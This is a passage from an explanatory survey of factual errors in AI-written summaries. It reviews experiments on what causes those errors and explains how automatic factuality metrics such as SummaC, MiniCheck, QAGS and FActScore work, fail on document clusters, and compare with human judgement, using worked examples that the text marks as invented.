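Here sim is the similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant of 0.05, and the sum covers the reference and five altered copies. The loss falls as the article's vector moves closer to the reference's vector than to the altered copies'. The third change puts a mask token in front of the article, as a cue to write the missing sentence. This suits XSum, whose references are the articles' opening sentences.

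Wan and Bansal took models with each kind of pretraining, fine-tuned them on XSum, and added the changes separately and together. In the table, "sentence errors" is the percentage of summary sentences in which an entailment model detected an error.

| Fine-tuning | Pretraining rule | ROUGE-L | Sentence errors | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PEGASUS | 33.2 | 60.0 | 24.1 |
| | FactPEGASUS | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.9 |
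| Contrastive training only | PEGASUS | 32.3 | 58.2 | 24.6 |
| | FactPEGASUS | 32.1 | 57.6 | 25.3 |
| Corrected references only | PEGASUS | 31.5 | 39.5 | 32.4 |
| | FactPEGASUS | 31.2 | 39.0 | 33.8 |
| All three changes | PEGASUS | 31.5 | 39.4 | 32.4 |
| | FactPEGASUS | 31.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 |

Correcting XSum's references accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It cut sentence errors by about 20 points with either kind of pretraining, while the new pretraining rule cut them by less than one. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the references cause errors than that gap-sentence pretraining does. On WikiHow, however, correcting the references made no difference by itself, and all three changes together reduced errors from 46.8 to 42.4 per cent.

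The pretraining rule mattered more before fine-tuning. With a mask token in front of the article and no training examples, the sentence error rate was 38.9 per cent with the new rule and 43.6 per cent with the old one. The new rule's FactCC score was also about 10 points higher, but FactCC had helped to choose the pretraining sentences, so the model had in effect been trained for that metric. If the PEGASUS model still wrote 30 per cent of each document's sentences in pretraining, some of the difference may also come from the number of sentences rather than the rule for choosing them.

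Fine-tuning on ordinary XSum examples then undid the benefit. Ten examples made both models less factual by these metrics, and training on the whole dataset raised sentence errors to about 60 per cent. With corrected references and contrastive training, errors instead fell from 38.9 per cent with no examples to 36.5 per cent with 100 and 33.0 per cent with 1,000. These were not strict few-shot tests, because Wan and Bansal used the full validation set to decide where to put the mask token.

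The change in style that comes with fine-tuning probably does not explain the rise from about 40 to 60 per cent. A model that starts to reword its source has more opportunities to get it wrong, but models trained on corrected references, which teach much the same style, stayed below 40 per cent.

Crowd workers judged 40 per cent of the complete system's XSum summaries factual, compared with 27 per cent for PEGASUS, and found the two about equally informative. They did not rate the versions with single changes, so the breakdown by cause depends on the metrics. All of these experiments summarised single documents.

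### Weak synthesis

A model trained on clean references could still misjudge what a cluster shows as a whole, because the fine-tuning objective does not require it to weigh one document against another. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) looked for this fault in two kinds of summary that have to reach a verdict: the short "critics' consensus" that the website Rotten Tomatoes publishes for each film, based on about 27 reviews on average, and Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical trials.

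A classifier trained to score sentiment from 0 to 1 measured each film summary's verdict. For consensus texts by the website's staff, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the share of critics who liked the film. The correlation was 0.73 for PEGASUS's summaries, 0.78 for PRIMERA's and 0.90 for GPT-4's. GPT-4's summaries were about four times as long as the staff's, which may have made their sentiment easier to measure.

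DeYoung and colleagues then shuffled each film's reviews 100 times and had the models write a new summary for each order. The sentiment of the summaries varied with the order of the reviews. On the medical data, reordering the trials could change a summary from reporting a significant effect to reporting none. GPT-4, which they tested with ten orders per cluster to save money, varied less than most of the models.

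In a second experiment they changed what the reviews had to say overall. They took films with mixed reviews and deleted between 10 and 100 per cent of the positive ones, then did the same with the negative ones. The comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, which 37 per cent of critics liked, can show how this works. Suppose it had 27 reviews, 10 of them positive. Deleting half of the positive reviews leaves 5 out of 22, or 23 per cent, so a summary should become clearly less favourable. One of the summaries that DeYoung and colleagues print for the full set says that the film "has its moments" but that its jokes are crass, and has a sentiment score of 0.41. If the summary of the reduced set scored 0.38, the model's response would be:

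Slope = change in sentiment ÷ change in the share of positive reviews = (0.41 − 0.38) ÷ (0.37 − 0.23) ≈ 0.2

The staff's summaries had a slope of about 1 across films. The models' slopes were generally lower, so their verdicts shifted much only when the reviews changed a lot. In the invented case, the second summary misrepresents the balance of opinion, as with the false consensus about chloroquine. A reader who checked it claim by claim would find nothing wrong, because five critics did like the film.

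The correlations fell too, most of all for GPT-4.

| Model | Original reviews | After deletions |
|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| LED | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| PRIMERA | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

A model that always moves in the right direction but not far enough can still have a high correlation. The two columns also cover different films, because the second test used only films with mixed reviews. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the original consensus texts in pretraining. GPT-4 had a particular opportunity to use memorised information, because its prompt included the film's title. It may have been able to retrieve the fact that critics disliked a film even after the researchers had deleted every bad review.

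For the medical test, they removed trials from 139 reviews with conflicting evidence until the statistical result should have flipped. GPT-4's summaries then matched the new result 53 per cent of the time, down from 64 per cent on the ordinary reviews. However, the classifier used to identify the summaries' verdicts is weak, and agreed with the statistics only 69 per cent of the time on Cochrane's own summaries. It classed one as reporting no significant effect when the statistics showed that ibuprofen helped children with migraine, probably because the text began by stressing the low quality of the evidence.

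These experiments changed the input documents directly, so they show that order affects the verdict and that the balance of evidence affects it too little. They don't show why, but a further test gives a clue. DeYoung and colleagues had PRIMERA write five different summaries of each film and kept the one whose sentiment best matched the reviews. The correlation with the reviews' sentiment rose from 0.78 to 0.88, higher than for the staff's texts. The model could therefore often write a summary with the right verdict but did not produce it by default. Part of this gain is circular because the same classifier chose and scored the summaries, but two of the researchers also preferred the chosen summaries in a blind comparison of 100 pairs.

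### Position in the input

Large language models tend to make less use of material in the middle of a long prompt. If a model has only a vague representation of the middle documents, it may also describe them less accurately. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, with models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. They used an entailment model, MiniCheck, to compare each summary sentence with each document separately, and credited the sentence to the document that supported it best. This measures faithfulness separately from coverage, because a summary that says little about the third document can still be right about it.

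On Multi-News, Multi-XScience, and scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed, faithfulness was generally highest for the first and last documents and lower in between. But Mixtral favoured the beginning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best in the middle on SummHay, a dataset with 100 documents per cluster.

This pattern is only a correlation, and it has two other possible explanations. The arXiv and PubMed "documents" are sections of one paper, so the middle ones may contain the methods and detailed results, which are harder to summarise. Also, a sentence that no document supports still has a best match, which could be almost arbitrary. The first explanation does not apply to Multi-News or Multi-XScience, where the order is random.

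Wan and colleagues also varied the order of the documents. They ranked them by similarity to the reference summary and put the most relevant ones first, in the middle or last. GPT-4o's faithfulness scores were as follows.

| Dataset | Original order | Most relevant first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
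| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |
| arXiv papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |

The order of the documents does seem to affect the score, particularly on SummHay, where the prompt runs to about 88,000 words and the scores range over 22 points. But the experiment doesn't support a general rule that putting the most relevant documents in the middle is worst. That order gave the lowest score on only two of the five datasets, and on Multi-News the gap was a single point on 100 clusters. On the scientific papers it gave the highest score. On Multi-News and Multi-XScience, the original random order beat all three sorted orders, which is odd if the position of the relevant documents is what matters.

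In another test, Wan and colleagues added documents one at a time. On Multi-News, most models scored higher for faithfulness as the cluster grew. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that models shift their focus towards the end of a long input. The scoring method may explain the rise instead, because each sentence gets the highest of its scores against the available documents, so an extra document can raise that score but never lower it.

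Telling GPT-4o to focus on certain documents helped somewhat. Summarising each document separately and then merging the results produced less faithful summaries than a single ordinary prompt.

### Position in the output

Errors may also depend on where a sentence comes in the summary. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, tested this on single long documents. They had four models summarise Wikipedia articles in either 100 to 200 words or up to 30 per cent of the article's length. They broke each summary into small claims, scored each claim by its best support in the source, and averaged the scores over each fifth of the summary. For articles of 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries scored 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61 from the first fifth to the last, which puts the last fifth 0.11 below the average of the other four.

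Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini showed a similar decline, which was milder in the short summaries. Mistral 7B did not show this decline, and its long summaries of 1,000-token articles scored 0.78 in the first fifth and 0.81 in the last. Llama's decline also appeared in summaries of scientific papers and government reports.

Yang and colleagues tested whether scores might fall near the end of a summary simply because summaries turn to minor or difficult points there. They scored human-written references from CNN/Daily Mail in the same way. The references' scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while scores for Llama's summaries fell below 0.6 at the end, which makes it less likely that the decline is a natural feature of summaries. The decline could also occur because closing sentences draw general conclusions. The scoring compares a claim with one piece of the source at a time, so it could mark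 down a fair conclusion that rests on several.

Yang and colleagues suspect that a model increasingly relies on its own earlier sentences instead of the source. They found that Llama's attention weights for the final sentence were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences, whereas Mistral's were similar throughout. This fits their explanation, but it is a correlation across a few models that also differ in many other ways. They did not change the attention weights to test whether that affected the errors.

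They did change how the models produced the summary. When Llama summarised a 7,000-token article in pieces and then merged the results, its score for the last fifth of the summary rose from 0.64 to 0.75. Wan and colleagues found instead that merging did harm, but they used GPT-4o to write summaries of around 200 words from several documents, while Llama, a much smaller model, was writing a far longer text about one. Shortening each step may help only when the output is long enough for the late decline to matter, and a typical Multi-News summary may not be.

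### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on prompts paired with the desired responses. *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* applies it to summarisation, with 19,530 examples in six languages. Human evaluators looked for errors in summaries of 100 documents, each summary covering a single document, by Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B before and after this training. Both were already chat models that could follow instructions, so the study tests extra training on human-written summaries rather than the general training that makes a chatbot.

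| Model | Unsupported event | Wrong detail | Wrong predicate | Wrong entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before | 17 | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Llama 2, after | 23 | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Vicuna, before | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Vicuna, after | 17 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

After training, unsupported events and wrong details became more common in both models, while wrong entities became less common. ROUGE-1 scores on the full test set rose from 21.5 to 37.7 for Llama 2 and from 22.9 to 38.0 for Vicuna, so they did not reflect the increase in unsupported events and wrong details.

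With only 100 documents, the increases could be due to chance. For Llama 2's unsupported events, treating the two sets of summaries as independent, the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 100 + 0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.11

The observed increase of 6 points is within the margin of 11. Vicuna's wrong details doubled, but that 8-point increase is also within its margin of about 9. A document-by-document comparison would be more sensitive. The two models changed in the same direction on three of the four error types, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

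Length probably does not explain the increase, since the training made the summaries more concise, which should have left less room for errors. The researchers suspect that the human-written references contain background information missing from the documents, and that the models learned to add such information. If so, the errors come from the same kind of unsupported detail as in XSum, and instruction tuning is not a separate cause. Training the same two models on corrected references would test this, but the study did not include this experiment.

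## How automatic factuality metrics work

Many of the experiments on the causes of errors relied on automatic factuality metrics such as FactCC and MiniCheck, because human readers are slow and expensive. These metrics compare a summary with its source documents instead of a human-written reference, so they work on clusters that nobody has summarised. Some use entailment models, some generate questions, some split the summary into small claims, and some have a model grade the whole text. Researchers designed nearly all of them for a single source document, and they can give wrong results when a cluster has several.

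### Entailment

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Early attempts to use such models on summaries compared the whole article with the whole summary and did little better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, attributed this to the length of the texts, because the models had been trained mainly on pairs of single sentences. In their example, the article does not support the last of the summary's three sentences, yet the model gave the whole summary a 0.91 probability of entailment.

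Their metric, SummaC, compares sentences instead. It scores every summary sentence against every source sentence, keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, and averages the results:

SummaC = (1 ÷ number of summary sentences) × Σ highest entailment score, for every summary sentence

In the same example, the highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

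This version is called SummaC-ZS, for "zero-shot", because it needs no training beyond that of the entailment model. One mistaken high score can make an unsupported sentence pass, so a second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the scores for a summary sentence. It divides the score range into 50 equal parts and counts the scores in each. A small network, which Laban and colleagues trained on 10,000 artificial examples, then turns the counts into one score. With five parts instead of 50, scores of 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 would become the counts 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1.

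A summary sentence may combine facts from two source sentences, so AlignScore compares it with longer chunks of the source, of about 350 tokens each. It keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these scores, as SummaC does. Its model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, found that small changes to names and numbers could mislead it. When they misspelt Napoleon's wife Marie Louise as "Mari Louze", the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. When they removed the comma from "2,000 ft" in a correct sentence, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02. They retrained the metric on about a tenth of the data, cleaned and supplemented with artificial changes to names and numbers. The sentence with the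 misspelt name then scored 0.44, and the one without the comma scored 0.86.

The checker in *MiniCheck* (2024) takes a whole document and one summary sentence, and classifies the sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0). With several documents, it keeps the highest verdict:

Verdict(sentence) = max MiniCheck(document, sentence), over all documents

One supporting document is therefore enough. To train the checker, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which a fact follows only from two sentences together. For example, "infections fell" might follow from one sentence reporting 40 infections last year and another reporting 30 this year. GPT-4 then wrote a version of each document that left out one of the two sentences and so no longer supported the fact. This taught the checker to combine sentences within a document, but the researchers designed it on the assumption that a single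 document can support each claim. They note that users could join several documents into one input, though none of their datasets required it.

### Questions and answers

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built the metric QAGS on this idea. It works as follows:

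1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. A version of BART writes questions to fit those answers. The program discards duplicates and questions that a question-answering model cannot answer from the summary, and keeps the 20 most probable.
3. The question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary.
4. The program compares each pair of answers by the words they share and averages the results.

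QAGS = (1 ÷ number of questions) × Σ F1(answer from source, answer from summary)

F1 is calculated as in ROUGE-1, but only on the two short answers. If one answer is "nearly 1,400 homes" (three words) and the other is "more than 2,000 homes" (four words), they share only the word "homes", so F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 4) = 0.29. The answers get some credit even though their numbers differ.

In an example from a rugby report, the model is asked who scored their first try of the season. It answers "Joel Moon" from the source and "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary, which exposes an error. When asked how many matches the team won, it answers "six matches" from both texts. This question is faulty because the source mentions an unbeaten run of six matches, which could include draws, but the matching answers still raise the score.

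*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested alternatives for each step. Its metric compares the answer found in the source directly with the phrase chosen from the summary, using a model trained on human ratings of answers instead of counting shared words. It also gives a score of 0 if the question-answering model predicts that the source contains no answer, because a model forced to answer might pick the right phrase from the wrong context and hide an error.

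An invented basketball result illustrates the difference between entailment metrics and question metrics. In the source, the Knicks beat the Rockets, but in the summary they beat the Bucks. The entailment metric gives a score of 0.08. The question metric generates "Who did the Knicks beat?", compares the answers "the Rockets" and "the Bucks", and gives 0.20. Both scores are low, but the question and its answers also show what is wrong.

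### Small claims

A long sentence can be partly right, so a single verdict on it loses information. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each one against a chosen source of knowledge:

FActScore = number of supported claims ÷ number of claims

Researchers compare language models by averaging this score over the prompts that each model answers. The score ignores omissions, so a summary that makes only one claim scores 100 per cent if that claim is correct.

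*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, lists three assumptions behind it: there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, all claims count equally, and pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. News clusters regularly violate the last assumption. Equal weighting is also questionable for news, because a wrong death toll lowers the score no more than a wrong weekday does.

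### Graders

Some metrics leave the comparison to a single model. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022) introduced UniEval, which grades several qualities with yes-or-no questions such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score depends on the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

Score = P(Yes) ÷ [P(Yes) + P(No)]

UniEval scores a text by asking a language model a yes-or-no question about it. For factual consistency, the question is whether the source supports the text. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. UniEval learned from good and artificially damaged news summaries, so its scores may partly reflect how closely a text resembles that training data. In *Can one size fit all?*, human-written passages from scientific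 papers scored only 0.66 for fluency, against 0.92 for human-written news summaries.

An LLM judge needs no special training. The prompt contains the source, the summary and instructions, and the model returns a verdict or a grade. Researchers have tried requesting the verdict directly, requesting step-by-step reasoning first, and working through the summary sentence by sentence. No fixed formula determines the grade from the evidence, so the grade depends a good deal on how the instructions are worded. For example, an instruction to judge whether "the documents support" a claim doesn't specify the verdict when one document supports it and another contradicts it.

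### Three reports and four claims

An invented cluster shows what can go wrong. Every report, claim and score in this example is made up. Reports A and B appeared in July, and report C followed in September. The summary makes four claims:

1. Northgate Hospital introduced stricter hand-washing rules in January.
2. Both hospitals reported fewer infections.
3. Northgate's new rules cost £20,000.
4. Patients welcomed the new rules.

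The table gives entailment scores for each source sentence and claim.

| Source sentence | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Northgate Hospital introduced stricter hand-washing rules in January, at a cost of £20,000. | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| A: Infections there then fell from 40 to 30. | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B: Southfield Hospital adopted the same rules in January. | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
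| B: Its infections fell from 50 to 35. | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C: Auditors have found that Northgate's new rules cost £60,000. | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C: The hospital's original figure left out staff training. | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

SummaC-ZS averages the bottom row:

(0.98 + 0.30 + 0.96 + 0.04) ÷ 4 = 0.57

The metric correctly scores the claims about the hand-washing rules and the invented welcome from patients, but incorrectly scores the other two. Both hospitals did report fewer infections, but report A covers only Northgate and report B covers only Southfield. Each report provides half of the evidence and gets a score of about 0.3. The metric uses only the maximum score, so it ignores the evidence in the other report.

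The claim about the cost passes with a score of 0.96 because report A gives the same cost. Report C corrects that cost, but the correction has an entailment score of 0.02, about the same as an unrelated sentence, so it does not affect the maximum.

An editor who used this score to improve the summary would make it worse. Deleting the true claim about infections raises the score to (0.98 + 0.96 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.66, while deleting the outdated cost lowers it to (0.98 + 0.30 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.44.

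FActScore's formula gives different results depending on how the checker handles the reports. If it checks each claim against one report at a time and accepts any support, only the claims about the January rules and the £20,000 cost pass:

2 ÷ 4 = 50 per cent

If the checker gets all three reports together, it can also accept the claim about both hospitals. Its verdict on the cost then depends on whether it follows report A or report C. If it follows A, three claims pass and the score is 75 per cent. If it follows C, the score is 50 per cent again, and the percentage alone would not show that the verdicts on the infections and the cost have both been reversed.

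Finer splitting can solve the problem with the two hospitals. "Both hospitals reported fewer infections" contains one claim about Northgate and another about Southfield, and each has a report that supports it. The summary then has five claims, of which four pass when checked one report at a time:

4 ÷ 5 = 80 per cent

But the outdated cost still passes. Splitting also can't help with a comparison such as "infections fell further at Southfield than at Northgate". The comparison is true (15 fewer against 10 fewer), but checking it requires both reports at once.

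### Combining scores across documents

Checking the whole cluster at once would avoid some of these mistakes, but many checkers were built for short inputs. *Can one size fit all?* describes two workarounds. Users can shorten the documents, which may remove the evidence for a claim, or score each document separately and combine the results. The researchers do not know whether shortening makes UniEval's scores too high or too low. They suggest LLM judges as a possible solution because these accept much longer inputs. Even a DUC 2007 cluster fits easily within the 131,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 accepts. A judge may still make poor use of the middle of such an input, as summarising models sometimes do.

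AlignScore's chunks are long enough to hold all three invented reports, so a single chunk could contain the evidence about both hospitals. Real articles are usually longer than one chunk, so evidence from two of them would usually be in different chunks. Taking the highest score over chunks would then fail in the same way as taking the highest score over sentences.

The maximum also becomes less reliable as the cluster grows. Suppose an entailment model misclassifies one in every 1,000 unrelated sentences as supporting a claim, and these errors are independent. An unsupported claim then has a 3 per cent chance of at least one false match in an article of 33 sentences (1 − 0.999³³), and a 28 per cent chance across ten such articles (1 − 0.999³³⁰).

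Peper and colleagues noticed another weakness: a summary can get a high SummaC score if all its content comes from one document. Their metric, MDSummaC, calculates SummaC-ZS for each document separately and averages the results:

MDSummaC = (1 ÷ number of documents) × Σ SummaC-ZS(document, summary), for every document

For the invented summary, this gives 0.57 for report A, 0.10 for report B and 0.05 for report C, with a mean of 0.24. Repeating the calculation for each claim shows how averaging differs from taking the maximum.

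| Claim | Highest score | Mean over reports | What the reports support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. January rules | 0.98 | 0.37 | True according to A |
| 2. Both hospitals | 0.30 | 0.20 | True according to A and B together |
| 3. Cost of £20,000 | 0.96 | 0.34 | Reported by A, corrected by C |
| 4. Patients' welcome | 0.04 | 0.03 | In none of them |
| Whole summary | 0.57 | 0.24 | |

Averaging lowers the score for the outdated cost, but it lowers the score for the January rules almost as much, because a report that contradicts a claim and a report that doesn't mention it both add almost nothing to the average. A claim that appears in only one of three reports can score no more than about 0.33, however accurate it is. MDSummaC would therefore penalise a summary of the Meng Wanzhou reports for including the American extradition request, which only one of them mentions.

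MDSummaC seems to measure how widely the documents share a summary's content more than whether the summary is faithful, which would help explain why its scores are so low on large clusters. On a scale of 0 to 100, PELMS's zero-shot summaries scored 38.6 on Multi-News (an average of 2.8 articles per cluster), 15.4 on DUC 2004 (ten articles) and 6.2 on MetaTomatoes (about 84 reviews). Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable. Even on the same dataset, a model that reports more details from individual articles will tend to score lower. GPT-4 averaged 11.6 and PELMS 19.7. Peper and colleagues describe GPT-4's score as relatively poor faithfulness, but some of the gap could come from differences in what the summaries include.

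A simple improvement would be to record each claim's highest contradiction score as well as its highest entailment score, since entailment models already calculate both. In the invented cluster, the £20,000 claim might then have 0.96 for entailment and 0.95 for contradiction, which would mark it as disputed. With a single source, leaving out the contradiction score does little harm, because a claim that the source contradicts normally has low entailment too. MiniCheck dropped the category because contradictions were rare in its datasets. But different documents in a cluster can support and contradict the same claim. The extra score would also cause false alarms. For example, an entailment model might well treat the two counts of evacuated homes in Colorado as a contradiction, although they cover different areas.

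Checking against single sentences can also miss claims attached to the wrong person or place. If the invented summary stated that Southfield's infections fell from 40 to 30, the best match would be report A's sentence "Infections there then fell from 40 to 30". Without the sentence before it, nothing shows that "there" means Northgate, so an entailment model might accept the claim. A checker that receives the whole document has the information to avoid this mistake. Summary sentences can have the same problem, since "both hospitals" means little by itself. The MiniCheck researchers had GPT-4 make such sentences self-contained. This changed between 11 and 57 per cent of the sentences, depending on the dataset, but didn't improve the checkers' accuracy. The researchers still think it will matter for longer and more complex texts.

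### Cost and transparency

MiniCheck reports the cost of checking about 13,000 claims with each method, at 2024 prices. The table's last column shows what a person can inspect afterwards.

| Method | Cost in dollars | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.20 | The best-matching chunk for each sentence |
| MiniCheck (largest version) | 0.24 | A verdict on each sentence |
| SummaC | 0.85 | The best-matching source sentence, in the ZS version |
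| QAFactEval | 1.87 | The questions and the answers |
| GPT-4 as judge | 107 | A verdict, and an explanation if the prompt requests one |
| GPT-4 after splitting into claims | 212 | A verdict on each small claim |

GPT-4 cost about 450 times as much as MiniCheck. Question-based metrics are cheaper than GPT-4 but slow. Two of them, FEQA and QuestEval, processed 34 and 23 articles a minute on one graphics processor, while Laban and colleagues' sentence-based metrics processed more than 430 on the same hardware.

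The number of checks rises quickly with several documents, because it is the number of claims multiplied by the number of documents. FActScore's test biographies are 110 to 150 words long and contain 26 to 41 claims each. Checking every claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. At the same density, a 250-word summary of a DUC 2007 cluster would contain about 60 claims, and checking each against 25 articles would take about 1,500 checks. A program could first search for the most relevant passages and check only those, but it might then miss the one article that corrects a figure.

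Splitting sentences into claims also multiplied the computation needed for checking by two to four in the MiniCheck study, with no consistent gain in accuracy. Its main advantage may be transparency, because separate verdicts on the claims in a long sentence show which part is wrong, while MiniCheck's single verdict on the whole sentence doesn't. SummaC-ZS is also easy to trace, because a person can look up the source sentence behind each score. In the invented cluster, that person would find report A's sentence about the £20,000 cost and have no reason to look at report C.

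### Recent detectors

The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a small classifier first released in 2023, compares two texts and gives a single consistency score. Scores below 0.5 count as hallucinations. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang, Wang and Meng, 2025), HHEM processed a test set in about 10 minutes, while KnowHalu, which retrieves evidence and reasons in several steps, needed about 8 hours for its queries alone. Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 instead look for errors in smaller parts of a summary.

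HHEM gave each summary a single score, so many summaries with errors passed because most of their sentences were correct. Zhang, Wang and Meng therefore divided each summary into segments, used KnowHalu to retrieve the matching source text, and had HHEM score each segment. They rejected a summary if any segment scored low. This raised the share of hallucinated summaries detected from 32 to 54 per cent, but lowered the share of sound summaries accepted from 79 to 69 per cent. The retrieval also required the 8 hours of queries again, so most of the time saved was lost.

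Rejecting a summary for its worst segment means using the lowest segment score instead of the average. The lowest score in the invented summary is 0.04, so the detector correctly rejects it at a threshold of 0.5. If an editor then deletes the claim about patients, the lowest score becomes 0.30, for the true claim about both hospitals. The detector would still reject the summary, and the outdated cost would still score 0.96.

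Other recent methods, such as the one in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, try to mark the exact words that are wrong. That method's assumption about which words a model can predict may not help when sources conflict, because "£20,000" is easy to predict from report A. *Attributable by Construction* deals with conflicts more directly, while the summary is being written, and its two-way entailment check should treat £20,000 and £60,000 as different claims. The reader then learns about the correction only if the summary includes both figures.

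## Tests of the metrics against human judgement

To find out how often a metric misjudges claims in real summaries, researchers have people label a set of summaries, run the metric on the same set and compare the results. Most of these tests use summaries of single articles, on which the best checkers now do moderately well. Results are much worse in the few tests that use real clusters of documents.

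### Balanced accuracy and correlation

When people label each summary as supported or unsupported, the usual measure is balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported summaries accepted + share of unsupported summaries rejected)

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give results for 558 summaries of news articles, of which human annotators had judged 501 supported and 57 unsupported. Their checker accepted 476 of the supported summaries and rejected 33 of the unsupported ones:

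½ × (476 ÷ 501 + 33 ÷ 57) = ½ × (95.0 + 57.9) = 76.5 per cent

The checker's ordinary accuracy was 91 per cent, but a program that accepted every summary would have reached 90. On balanced accuracy, the checker scored 76.5 per cent and that program would score 50, the same as tossing a coin. The checker still accepted 24 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and 25 of the 58 summaries it rejected were supported.

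When people grade summaries on a scale, researchers usually calculate a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For human grades x and metric scores y, Pearson's correlation is:

r = Σ(x − mean x)(y − mean y) ÷ √[Σ(x − mean x)² × Σ(y − mean y)²]

Suppose that two summarisers, A and B, each write three summaries.

| Summary | Human grade (1 to 5) | Metric score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.5 |
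| A2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| A3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| B2 | 4 | 0.7 |
| B3 | 5 | 0.6 |

Over all six summaries, the correlation r is 0.5 ÷ √(10 × 0.175) = 0.38. The metric ranks the two systems correctly on average, with B ahead of A by 4 to 2 on human grades and by 0.7 to 0.4 on the metric. Within each system, however, the correlation is −1, and the worst summary gets the highest score. A developer could therefore use this metric to choose between A and B, but an editor using it to find the worst of B's three summaries would pick the best one.

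### AggreFact

Many published tests of metrics relied on summaries from old models, whose mistakes are often easy to spot. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combines nine sets of human labels into a benchmark called AggreFact and groups the summaries by the kind of model that wrote them. Each summary covers a single article from CNN/Daily Mail or XSum. The table gives balanced accuracy on CNN/Daily Mail. In the first three columns, each metric has a separate pass mark for each dataset and group of models, chosen on validation data, while in the last column each metric has a single pass mark.

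| Metric | Older networks | Early transformers | BART, PEGASUS and T5 | BART, PEGASUS and T5, one pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 70.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 67.8 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a verdict | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 56.3 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, QAFactEval was the best metric for summaries from older networks, but it scored nearly 19 points lower on those from BART, PEGASUS and T5. Since older networks produced about 70 per cent of the test summaries, a score for the whole set mostly measures how well a metric finds errors that current models rarely make. Scores did not fall in this way on XSum, where several metrics did slightly better on the newer models' summaries.

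The ranking also depends on how researchers set the pass mark. On the newer models, SummaC-Conv scored highest of these metrics with separate pass marks and second lowest with a single pass mark. The margins of error in the last column are 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain some of the reordering but probably not all of it.

The human labels were not always consistent either. When Tang and colleagues removed duplicates, they found 100 summaries that two datasets had labelled differently. In 98 cases the conflict was between FRANK and the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues, the two studies that gave different error rates for BERTS2S. Tang and colleagues settled these cases themselves.

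### Current scores

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* is AggreFact's main successor. It contains 29,320 claims from the AggreFact summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5 and from nine other datasets, which include summaries of meetings and answers by large language models. A checker's score is its average balanced accuracy over the 11 datasets, none of which was built from summaries of document clusters.

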